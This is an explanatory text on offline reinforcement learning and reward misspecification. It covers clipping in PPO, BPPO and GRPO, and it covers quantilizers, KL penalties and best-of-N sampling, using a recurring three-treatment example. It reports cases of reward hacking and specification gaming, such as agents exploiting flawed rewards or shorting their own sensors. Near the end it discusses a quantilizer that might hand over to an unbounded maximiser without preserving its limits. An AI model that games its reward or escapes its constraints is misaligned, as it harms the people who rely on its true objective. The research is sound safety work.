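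The researchers trained Q-values on recorded actions only, then looked for the action with the highest estimate in each state. In a dataset from a partly trained hopping robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62 out of a possible 1. The actions with the highest estimates averaged 0.95 without layer normalisation and 0.94 with it. Normalisation alone did little to stop the estimates from peaking near the edge of the permitted range.

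Their method, PARS, makes two changes to TD3+BC and uses the average or minimum of several value networks. First, it multiplies the rewards by a constant while using layer normalisation, which makes the network separate nearby actions more finely. Raising the estimate of a recorded action then has less effect on actions far from the data. Second, it trains the Q-values of impossible actions, which lie 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range, towards the lowest possible return. In the dose example, these would include doses of 4,000 mg and more. The estimates should therefore start to fall somewhere below those doses, with little direct effect on doses that doctors could prescribe.

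PARS is designed to rate unrecorded actions below the best recorded ones, whether or not they are worse. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, the true values kept rising outside the data, but PARS's reward scaling still pulled the estimates there down. This is the same drawback as avoiding C when C is worth 0.9. The researchers report results that match or exceed the previous best on D4RL, and success on AntMaze Ultra, a larger maze.

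### The case for penalties

One practical advantage of penalties is their simplicity. TD3+BC needs only a few extra lines of code and no model of β, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a strong baseline. TD3+BC also works for policies that choose a single dose or torque, which a ratio limit doesn't allow.

Penalties also respond to how much better an action seems. RBI raises C's probability to 0.075 whether its estimate is 0.9 or 0.61. With a KL weight of 0.2, an estimate of 0.61 raises it only to 0.07, while an estimate of 0.9 raises it to 0.25. This sensitivity is useful when the estimates are reliable. With ten equally common, well-recorded treatments, a KL weight of 0.02 would give the best one a probability of 94% if its estimate were 0.1 above the others, compared with 20% under a ratio limit of 2. But the same weight would raise the probability just as much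 if the difference of 0.1 were based on five patients per treatment, so the user must know where the estimates are reliable or make the weight depend on the number of records.

On standard benchmarks, a well-designed penalty method does about as well as the best support constraints. The totals below cover the same nine locomotion and six AntMaze datasets as the earlier comparison. The totals for TD3+BC, CQL and ReBRAC are sums of the scores that Tarasov and colleagues report.

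| Method | Constraint | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, tuned | penalty on distance | 648.7 | 172.5 |
| CQL | penalty on Q-values | 697.7 | 303.6 |
| ReBRAC | penalty on distance, in policy and values | 796.2 | 461.2 |
| ANQ | distance from recorded actions | 808.2 | 441.6 |
| OSC | bonus for density above a threshold | 818.2 | 374.3 |

TD3+BC and ReBRAC penalise the same squared distance, but their locomotion scores differ by more than those of any two of the top three methods. ReBRAC's lead over ANQ on AntMaze is small compared with the variation between ReBRAC's training runs, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 25 points on each of the two largest mazes. CQL's AntMaze scores date from its 2020 paper and might improve with more tuning.

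These scores also depend on trying policies in the simulator. Tarasov and colleagues calculated the expected locomotion score from training several policies with randomly chosen settings, testing each one and keeping the best. ReBRAC's expected score rises from 62.0 with one policy to 75.6 with ten, while IQL's rises from 65.0 to 73.6. In a hospital, testing ten policies would mean treating patients with all of them, including the policies trained with too weak a penalty.

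## PPO, BPPO and clipping of the probability ratio

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a range of probability ratios much like RBI's but does not enforce it. Its training objective merely stops rewarding further changes once the ratio has left the range. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for online learning, where the program keeps collecting new data. Behavior PPO (BPPO) later applied the same objective to fixed datasets, and variants of PPO are now commonly used to train language models.

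### The clipped objective

Let π_old be the policy that collected the latest data, and let c = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s). Let Â be the action's estimated advantage, its value minus the value of the state. PPO maximises the average, over the collected data, of

min( c · Â, clip(c, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ).

The clip function replaces any c outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the term as Â · min(c, 1 + ε) for a positive advantage and Â · max(c, 1 − ε) for a negative one. With the common choice ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action therefore stops increasing the term once c reaches 1.2, and lowering the probability of a bad action stops increasing it once c falls to 0.8.

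Training on one state can change the policy in other states because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. If this accidentally triples the probability of an action that looks bad, the objective does not clip the penalty, and further training pushes the probability back down. If it triples the probability of an action that looks good, the objective is flat and doesn't pull the ratio back to the limit of 1.2. Offline training most needs this correction for overestimated actions, but those actions look good, so the objective doesn't provide it.

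Clipping has no effect on the first step after new data arrive, because the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same slope at c = 1. PPO reuses each batch for many steps, and clipping can affect the later ones. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, the best KL penalty scored 0.74, and training with neither scored −0.39.

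### Many policies reach the maximum

In an appendix, Sarafian and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises PPO's objective is not unique. With β as the old policy, they separate the actions in a state by the sign of their advantages, which gives

Σ_good β · Â · min(c, 1 + ε) − Σ_bad β · |Â| · max(c, 1 − ε).

The first sum stops growing once every good action has a ratio of at least 1 + ε, and the second stops shrinking once every bad action has a ratio of at most 1 − ε. Any policy that meets both conditions maximises the objective.

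The doctors' policy has an estimated value of 0.545, so the estimated advantages of treatments A, B and C are −0.045, 0.055 and 0.355. With ε = 0.5, the conditions require a probability of at most 0.35 for A, at least 0.375 for B and at least 0.075 for C. The minimum probabilities for B and C add up to 0.45, and the program may distribute the other 0.55 in any way that keeps A at or below 0.35.

| Policy | A | B | C | π/β for C | Clipped objective | True value |
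|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBI (0.5, 1.5) | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 0.0225 | 0.515 |
| Spare probability to A and B | 0.35 | 0.575 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 0.0315 | 0.535 |
| All spare probability to B | 0 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 0.0315 | 0.57 |
| All spare probability to C | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 12.5 | 0.0315 | 0.35 |

The last three policies score the same on PPO's objective, but their true values range from well above the doctors' 0.51 to well below it. The program could also give the spare 0.55 of probability to a treatment that no doctor ever prescribed, because the objective averages only over recorded actions.

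The program's starting point, policy representation and search method determine which maximiser it finds. Suppose it stores one score per treatment, makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score, and increases the objective in small steps from the doctors' policy. It then stops at about (0.35, 0.57, 0.08), which is worth 0.53. C's ratio ends at about 1.7, past the clipping point, because A's probability is still falling and part of what it loses goes to C. This outcome is fairly harmless, but it results from the search rather than the objective.

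Sarafian and colleagues wrote a procedure that maximises the objective directly and gives all the spare probability to the action with the highest estimate. They call this the unsafe approach, and for the three treatments it produces the worst policy in the table.

With ε = 0.5, raising every good action's probability by half leaves some probability to spare only if the good actions have less than two thirds of the recorded probability. If they have more, the total would exceed 1, so lowering every bad action's probability to zero improves PPO's objective. This may be why PPO's scores on the human Atari games resembled those of RBI with limits of (0, 2).

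### Fixed and moving references

After each round of updates, PPO collects new data with the new policy, which becomes the next π_old. The range therefore limits how much the policy changes in each round but not its total change over many rounds. If each round can raise an action's probability by a factor of 1.2, ten rounds can raise it by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The probability of treatment C could rise from 0.05 to 0.31 in ten rounds and reach 1 in seventeen, even if every round stayed within the limit.

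In online training, new data would correct C's estimate long before the seventeenth round. If the data were a fixed record, the seventeenth round would still use the same five patients as the first. RBI avoids this problem offline by taking only one step from the estimated β.

### Behavior PPO

Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that PPO's caution already suits it to fixed datasets. Their method, BPPO, has four steps:

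1. Clone the recorded behaviour to get a first policy, β̂.
2. Estimate the Q-values of the recorded behaviour, using the next recorded action in each target, and the value of each state from recorded returns.
3. At recorded states, sample actions from the current reference policy and improve the policy with the clipped objective.
4. If the new policy has a higher return than the reference, make it the new reference, and repeat from step 3.

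The second step avoids the feedback that occurs in ordinary Q-learning, because no target depends on an unrecorded action. But the third step still must estimate the values of sampled actions that may be missing from the record. The fourth step is also hard offline, because the program cannot try either policy.

The argument for improvement starts from the same formula as RBI's, which expresses the difference between two policies through advantages at the states the new policy visits. An offline program cannot observe those states, so Zhuang and colleagues use the recorded states and bound the resulting error. For the first update they derive

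J(π) − J(β̂) ≥ G − 4γM · D_max · D − 2γM · D_max · U.

Here J is a policy's expected return, G is the improvement calculated at recorded states, M is the largest absolute advantage, and D_max is the largest total variation between π and β̂ in any state. D is the sum of the total variation over discounted visits. U is the sum of 1 − β̂(a|s) over the recorded actions, and measures how badly the clone fits the record. Later updates add a third penalty, which grows with how far the reference has moved from β̂.

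Halving every change in probability halves G and divides the first penalty by four, because that penalty is a product of two distances. If it were the only penalty, a small enough step would always help, which is the usual argument for online methods. But the second penalty only halves, as G does, so smaller steps cannot make an unfavourable bound favourable.

The derivation also understates the penalties. It omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the bound on how much the distribution of visited states can shift, and it gives the total variation distance between a single recorded action and the cloned policy as (1 − β̂(a|s))/2 when the correct value is 1 − β̂(a|s). With continuous actions, this distance is 1 for any smooth policy. The last penalty then exceeds any possible G whenever γ is above 0.5, so the bound cannot guarantee improvement on the robot tasks used to test BPPO.

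The bound also assumes correct advantages. The program estimates C's advantage at 0.355, but the true value is −0.31. Limiting the mix of states does not correct this error.

### The shrinking range

BPPO clips the probability ratio c to between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, because total variation is half the average of |c − 1|. Since the reference policy changes, Zhuang and colleagues also shrink the range by multiplying ε by 0.96 at each of the first 200 training steps. With ε starting at 0.25, the range narrows from 0.5–1.5 to within about 0.00014 of 1.

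This slows the drift, but the resulting limit is too loose to be useful. If the reference moved at every step and an action gained as much as its range allowed each time, its probability could grow by a factor of about 70,000 in those 200 steps. In practice it grew much less. In plots for the hopping robot, the ratio to the clone stayed within the original range when ε shrank and left it when ε was constant. The learning rate also decreased over the same 200 steps, which must have slowed the drift too.

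Performance depended on how fast ε shrank. Training could collapse when ε stayed constant or shrank by 10% per step. The starting value mattered less. Results were similar for starting values between 0.05 and 0.3 on most datasets, though 0.1 was clearly the best on one of the hopping datasets.

### Results for BPPO

The table gives total D4RL scores. The Adroit tasks use a simulated robot hand, and the Kitchen tasks use a simulated robot arm. The last column shows the highest total among the earlier methods in the main comparison, which included CQL, TD3+BC and IQL.

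| Tasks | Clone | BPPO | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, nine datasets | 555.5 | 751.0 | 698.5 |
| Adroit, eight datasets | 131.6 | 291.4 | 155.2 |
| Kitchen, three datasets | 144.0 | 211.0 | 159.8 |
| AntMaze, six datasets | 245.0 | 483.3 | 378.0 |

BPPO scored much higher overall than the cloned policy it started from, though on one dataset for the running robot the score rose only from 43.5 to 44.0. On locomotion, three other methods listed in an appendix scored between 818.9 and 870.8, as high as or higher than the best support constraints. BPPO's AntMaze total is the highest of any method described so far, but on four of the six datasets the researchers cloned only the runs that reached the goal, which gave BPPO a better starting policy than cloning the full dataset would have.

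In more direct tests of the moving reference, BPPO consistently beat a version that always clipped against the clone, even after the researchers had tuned both. It also beat versions that re-estimated the Q-values for each new reference. The best combination therefore let the policy move gradually away from the clone while still estimating each action's value under the recorded behaviour.

This is risky because the advantage estimates may be wrong. In the example with three treatments, repeated updates with the same advantages would move the policy towards always prescribing C. Mistakes may do less harm in locomotion and maze tasks than in a hospital, and the researchers could test the policies in a simulator.

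### Clipping in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train models to solve problems. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but estimates advantages without a value network. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and every token in a wrong one about −0.58.

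*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, popularized unequal clipping ranges. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so the upper clip never restrains it because a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* reports that the model's choices quickly became almost deterministic, and that the tokens stopped by the upper clip mostly had low probabilities. The method raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8.

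This small difference compounds because the reference policy is updated each round. A token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.1 in ten rounds with a ratio limit of 1.28, compared with thirteen rounds with a limit of 1.2. The wider range kept the model's choices more varied. Adding it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 36% to 38%, while all the changes together raised it from 30% to 50%. Because the changes were added one after another, these figures do not isolate the effect of each.

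The lower limit stayed at 0.8 because reducing it could drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero, which RBI's lower limit also guards against. Experiments in *BAPO* (2025) support both choices. Raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of variety, while loosening the lower limit reduced performance and sped up that loss. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that clipping at the lower limit increases variety and clipping at the upper limit decreases it.

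Recent papers still use unequal ranges. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) clips the ratio to 0.78–1.28, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses a higher upper limit for prolonged training, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) uses an unequal range for a model that interprets short video dramas. GSPO, described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), clips a single ratio for the whole answer because the reward also applies to the whole answer.

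### Rare tokens

Several papers from 2026 criticize the use of the probability ratio. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) compares a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first change multiplies the probability by 100 but raises it by only about 0.001. The second lowers it by 0.19, yet its ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual clipping range. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that clipping restricts updates too much for rare tokens and too little for common ones. Its method, DPPO, blocks an update if the policy has already moved too far, measured by total variation or KL divergence, and the update would move it further.

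This argument is the opposite of the one for RBI, which limits ratios rather than total variation because ratio limits hold back rare actions. The arguments differ because RBI works from a fixed record, while a language model in training keeps writing new answers. If a rare token leads to wrong answers, training on the next batches will lower its probability again. The main drawback of holding back rare tokens in this setting is that the model may never produce a better line of reasoning.

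*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also finds that clipping mostly affects rare tokens, and it limits the variance of the ratio instead. The ratio averages 1 under the old policy, so its variance is Σ(π − π_old)²/π_old. CQL penalises the same sum, with β in place of π_old. Limiting the variance lets the ratio for one rare token change a great deal if the ratios for most others change little.

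### The tie to the original model

None of these clipping rules keeps a model close to the one that training started from, because they all compare it with a recent version of itself. GRPO therefore adds a second reference, a frozen copy of the initial model, and subtracts a KL penalty for departing from it. The penalty discourages the drift that can build up over many updates, even when clipping controls the size of each one.

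DAPO drops the penalty. Its researchers argue that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* adds that a fixed reference restricts the exploration that such training is meant to encourage. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty a model may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

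DAPO's case for dropping the penalty applies to problems whose final answers a program can check. DAPO notes that when people train a model on human preferences, they aim to change its behaviour without taking it too far from the initial model.

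## Quantilizers and upper limits against a wrong reward

When people train a language model on human preferences, the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will like. Some of its predictions are wrong, which is another reason to keep the trained model close to its starting point. Any reward can be wrong, and if it leaves out something that matters, more data will not help, because the program will only learn the wrong reward more accurately.

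Suppose the reward for treating high blood pressure counts only blood pressure over the following months. Treatment C lowers blood pressure very well but damages the kidneys years later. Its measured value is 0.9, but the hidden harm is 0.7, so its true value is 0.2. Treatments A and B have no hidden harms. With 100,000 recorded visits, the estimate of 0.9 would be very accurate, so SPIBB would prescribe C to everybody. RBI would still cap the probability of prescribing C at 0.075.

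### Sampling from the top of the reference policy

Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a method for this problem in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market, with an objective that doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser takes the action with the highest measured value. A quantilizer ranks the actions by measured value and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. It then samples one of these actions in proportion to its probability under the reference policy. The reference policy might describe how likely a person is to take each action.

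With q = 0.5 and the doctors' policy as the reference, C ranks first and contributes 0.05, B contributes 0.25, and A contributes the remaining 0.20. Dividing by 0.5 gives probabilities of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for A, B and C, with a true value of 0.52. Actions tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to the reference policy, a rule that *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes in its definition. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it always takes the highest-ranked action that the reference policy ever takes.

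### The bound on hidden costs

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. An action that lies entirely within the top fraction gets a probability of β/q, an action that the cutoff splits gets less, and all the others get zero. Now let c(a) be any cost that the reward leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (β(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ β(a) · c(a).

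The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. The doctors' policy has an expected hidden cost of 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 has an expected hidden cost of 0.07, exactly the maximum this limit allows, and always prescribing C has one of 0.7. The limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the hidden cost is or which action causes it.

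Taylor also showed that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher measured value. If a policy gives some action more than 1/q times its reference probability, and only that action has a hidden cost, the policy's expected cost exceeds the bound. A policy that satisfies the bound for every possible cost must therefore keep every action's probability at or below β/q. The best policy under these limits raises the highest-ranked actions to their limits first, as Max-Reroute does, and that policy is the quantilizer.

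The choice of q determines how much the program trusts the measured reward:

| q | A | B | C | Measured value | Hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.035 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.117 | 0.533 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.175 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
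| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The measured value rises all the way down the table, but the true value peaks at q = 0.3. A designer who sees only the measured value can't tell where the peak is.

### How quantilizers relate to two-sided limits

RBI's policy is a mixture of the reference policy and a quantilizer. Its lower limit gives every action at least c_min · β, which uses up c_min of the total probability. The remaining 1 − c_min can add at most (c_max − c_min) · β to any action. Dividing this remainder by 1 − c_min gives a policy with an upper limit and no lower limit, and the best such policy is a quantilizer. The whole solution is therefore

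π = c_min · β + (1 − c_min) · π_q, with q = (1 − c_min)/(c_max − c_min),

where π_q is the quantilizer. Limits of (0.5, 1.5) give q = 0.5. Averaging (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) with the doctors' (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) gives (0.55, 0.375, 0.075), which is the RBI policy.

When the two limits are equally far from 1, q is 0.5. The three RBI settings tested on human Atari games therefore all used the same quantilizer, mixed with 50%, 25% or 0% of the cloned policy. The 0% setting, a pure quantilizer, was the one whose score collapsed in Montezuma's Revenge. It has no lower limit to keep the program from dropping an action it needs later.

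### When the measured reward is too low

The cost bound assumes that the reward never understates how good an action is. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without this assumption. An action's true value is its measured value plus a hidden part. If the hidden part averages at least −k under the reference policy and is never positive, the quantilizer's true value is at least its measured value minus k/q. With k = 0.035 and q = 0.3, the guarantee is 0.65 − 0.117 = 0.533, which is exactly the quantilizer's true value in the example.

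If the hidden part can be as high as a positive number h, the guarantee falls by a further h(1 − q)/q. With h = 0.1 it drops to 0.30, well below the doctors' 0.51. The quantilizer can actually do this badly, for example if A and B each have a hidden benefit of 0.1 and C has a hidden harm of 2.6. The average under the doctors' policy is still −0.035, because the common benefits offset most of the rare harm. The quantilizer gives C to 17% of patients instead of 5%, so the harm more than triples while the benefits shrink.

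If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only an exact copy of the reference policy has any guarantee. Carey proves that if hidden costs have a known maximum but benefits have none, the best guarantee comes from either copying the reference policy or maximising the measured reward, never from a quantilizer in between.

Carey also notes that methods such as TD3+BC, which choose a single continuous action by weighing reward against imitation, have no such guarantee. A hidden harm that occurred only at the exact dose TD3+BC chose would barely affect the doctors' average results but would affect every patient under the new policy.

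### Rewards that are wrong in a few states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies rewards that are wrong only in some states. It cites a boat-racing program that learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, earning a high score but losing every race. It also describes a hypothetical house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor.

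They first prove that no method works without assumptions about the errors. For any environment with rewards between 0 and 1, there is another with the same observed rewards but a true reward of 1 − r wherever the first has r. The program's observations are the same in both, so any gain in true reward in one is an equal loss in the other.

They then assume that at most m of the |S| states have wrong rewards, that high rewards are common, and that the program can reach any state and stay there. A program that maximises the observed reward may still settle in a state with a wrong reward. A program that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward may do the same, because it cannot find out which rewards are wrong.

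Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)|S| states qualify, and at most m of these are wrong, so the average true reward per step is at least

δ · (1 − m/((1 − δ)|S|)).

The best choice is δ = 1 − √(m/|S|), which makes the guarantee (1 − √(m/|S|))². If 0.1% of states have wrong rewards, the agent earns at least about 0.94 of a possible 1.

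This agent samples evenly from states and doesn't use anyone's habits. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a state worth almost 1, and all the others lead to a state that looks slightly better but is worth nothing. Softmax, which chooses actions at random but favours higher values, nearly always ends up in the worthless state. The quantilising agent goes to each state half the time. Its advantage comes from sampling states rather than actions. A quantilizer whose reference policy makes all actions equally likely would do no better than softmax, because almost every action leads to the worthless state.

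The researchers tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Method | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
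| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

All three thresholds allow the same tiles, so by the agent's definition they should perform equally well. An even choice among the allowed tiles would earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The results with two and four goals are close to this, but those with one goal are lower and vary widely with δ, which the definition doesn't explain. Individual runs also varied a lot, because an agent that picks the wrong tile stays there.

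In most tasks, a program can't collect rewards by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version of the quantilizer that samples among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. They call it impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In each task, the quantilizer learned to imitate the fraction q of human-played episodes with the highest measured reward. For comparison, Carey trained one program to imitate all the episodes and another to maximise the measured reward.

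In Mountain Car, the measured reward was the car's distance to the right, and the maximising program stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line. In Hopper, the reward was how far the robot leaned forward, and the maximiser made the robot lean until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, and the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. Carey counted this trick as a hidden cost.

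The quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Only Video Pinball meets the conditions of the guarantee, so the theory doesn't explain this pattern. The method probably succeeded in Hopper partly because people who leaned further forward also tended to play better, so selecting their episodes gave the program better examples. The amount of data may matter too, since the top 1% of episodes is about 38 in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

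### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Developers of language models usually guard against a wrong reward with a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's success depends on how often very large errors in the reward occur. Errors are light-tailed if the chance of one above t falls at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Loosening the penalty allows the best policies to reach arbitrarily high true value when errors are light-tailed, but when they are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high measured reward while being no more useful than the original model.

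Suppose the probability that the reward overrates one of the original model's answers by more than t is 1/t². A policy could draw 0.1% of its answers from those overrated by more than a million and otherwise behave like the original model. Its average measured reward would rise by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.02 nats. If it instead drew 1% of its answers from those overrated by more than 10,000, the gain would be at least 100 and the divergence about 0.13 nats. Exploiting the larger errors therefore raises the measured reward more with less divergence. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the first policy would have a divergence of about 1,000 nats.

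A ratio limit prevents this. With q = 0.01, an answer that the original model gives one time in a trillion can become at most a hundred times as likely. If the errors follow the 1/t² rule, the average overestimate under any policy with this limit is at most 20. Even with this bound, the quantilizer may be hardly better than the original model if most answers in the top 1% are there because the reward overrates them.

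Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, because such distributions are common in real applications.

### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest reward. This limits the probability ratio to N, for the same reason that BCQ's ten proposals limited it to ten. The average of any hidden cost is therefore at most N times its original value, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

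Best-of-two gives the three treatments probabilities of (0.49, 0.41, 0.10), with a measured value of 0.58 and a true value of 0.51. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 does slightly better on both, though only the improvement in measured value is guaranteed. Best-of-N is easier to use because it doesn't require calculating the probability of an answer.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how an imperfect reward affects this method. Let ε² be the reward's average squared error on the original model's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a new policy π is at most

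√( ε² · Σ π(a)²/β(a) ),

where β is now the original model. The sum is the average probability ratio under π, and it equals 1 plus the χ² divergence that CQL penalises. With best-of-N it is at most N. If ε = 0.1, the average error is therefore at most 0.2 with four samples, but the bound rises to 1 with a hundred.

Huang and colleagues also prove that some of this risk is unavoidable. Every selection method does worse in some cases than a good comparison policy, by at least a quarter of this square root, calculated for that policy. A method can't reliably pick out good answers that the original model hardly ever gives, because the reward may be badly wrong about them.

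In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N improved accuracy at first, but as N grew further, accuracy fell while the measured reward kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as this pattern, in which the true reward falls beyond some threshold while the measured reward and the KL divergence keep growing. In the treatment example, the threshold is q = 0.3.

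Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N answers and accepts them at random in a way that imposes a χ² penalty. Its accuracy levelled off instead of falling as N increased. The user must still choose the strength of the penalty, but can add samples without making the result worse.

Sriraman and Block (2026) view best-of-N more favourably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats one from the original model, and assume that the reward usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly. Under these conditions, best-of-N with the right N is optimal, but too large an N still leads to reward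 hacking.

Their remedy penalises the total probability by which a policy exceeds an upper limit of M times the original:

Σ max(0, π(a) − M · β(a)).

With M = 2, always prescribing C has a penalty of 0.9, and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 has none. Sriraman and Block prove that the resulting method is optimal for win rate and doesn't get worse as N grows. They also show that the χ² method can do arbitrarily worse by this measure.

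Win rate measures how often an answer is better, but not by how much. A policy that gives slightly better answers 99% of the time and disastrous ones 1% of the time has a win rate of 99%. The result therefore provides little information about large hidden harms.

Other methods change the reward used to choose among samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each answer's reward, on the grounds that reward models are accurate only for typical answers. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara and Uchibe, 2025) shows that adding a regularisation term to best-of-N amounts to optimising for the worst case within a set of possible reward errors.

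### Harmful reference policies and rare disasters

The cost bound is low only if the reference policy's own cost is low. If doctors already prescribed C to 40% of patients, its hidden cost would be 0.28, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could double it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. This is safe even if nobody can identify the rotten one, as long as somebody knows that the heap is mostly good. The paper also raises the question of where such trusted distributions would come from.

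MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions have large good and bad effects that nearly cancel. Suppose half of a person's usual actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The average effect is zero, but the expected harm, not counting the benefits, is 5. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could select only harmful actions, which would make the average effect a harm of 10.

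Rare but enormous harms are even harder to control. Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, and the action does a million units of harm, for an expected harm of 1 per decision. With q = 0.01, the action's probability can rise to one in ten thousand and the expected harm to 100. If the action's measured reward is very high because it exploits an error in the reward, it ranks near the top and its probability rises by the full factor of 100. Keeping the expected harm below 2 would require q to be above 0.5, which leaves little room to improve on the reference policy.

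*Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, but also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning. Designers will probably feel pressure to lower q, because finding a one-in-a-million plan requires a q of about one millionth. The bound then allows hidden harm to increase a millionfold.

A quantilizer might also build, or hand over to, another program that maximises the reward without limits. MIRI argues that it will seldom do this if the reference policy seldom does. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its own limits when it improves itself or builds a successor. Both points can be true, because the upper limit makes an unusual handover unlikely in any one decision but doesn't rule it out. Over a long series of decisions, the bound can grow until it offers no protection.

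## Where limits set state by state fail

Most methods described so far compare the policy with the doctors' choices one state at a time. A policy can pass this check in every state and still do badly over a whole course of treatment.

### Common actions in rare states

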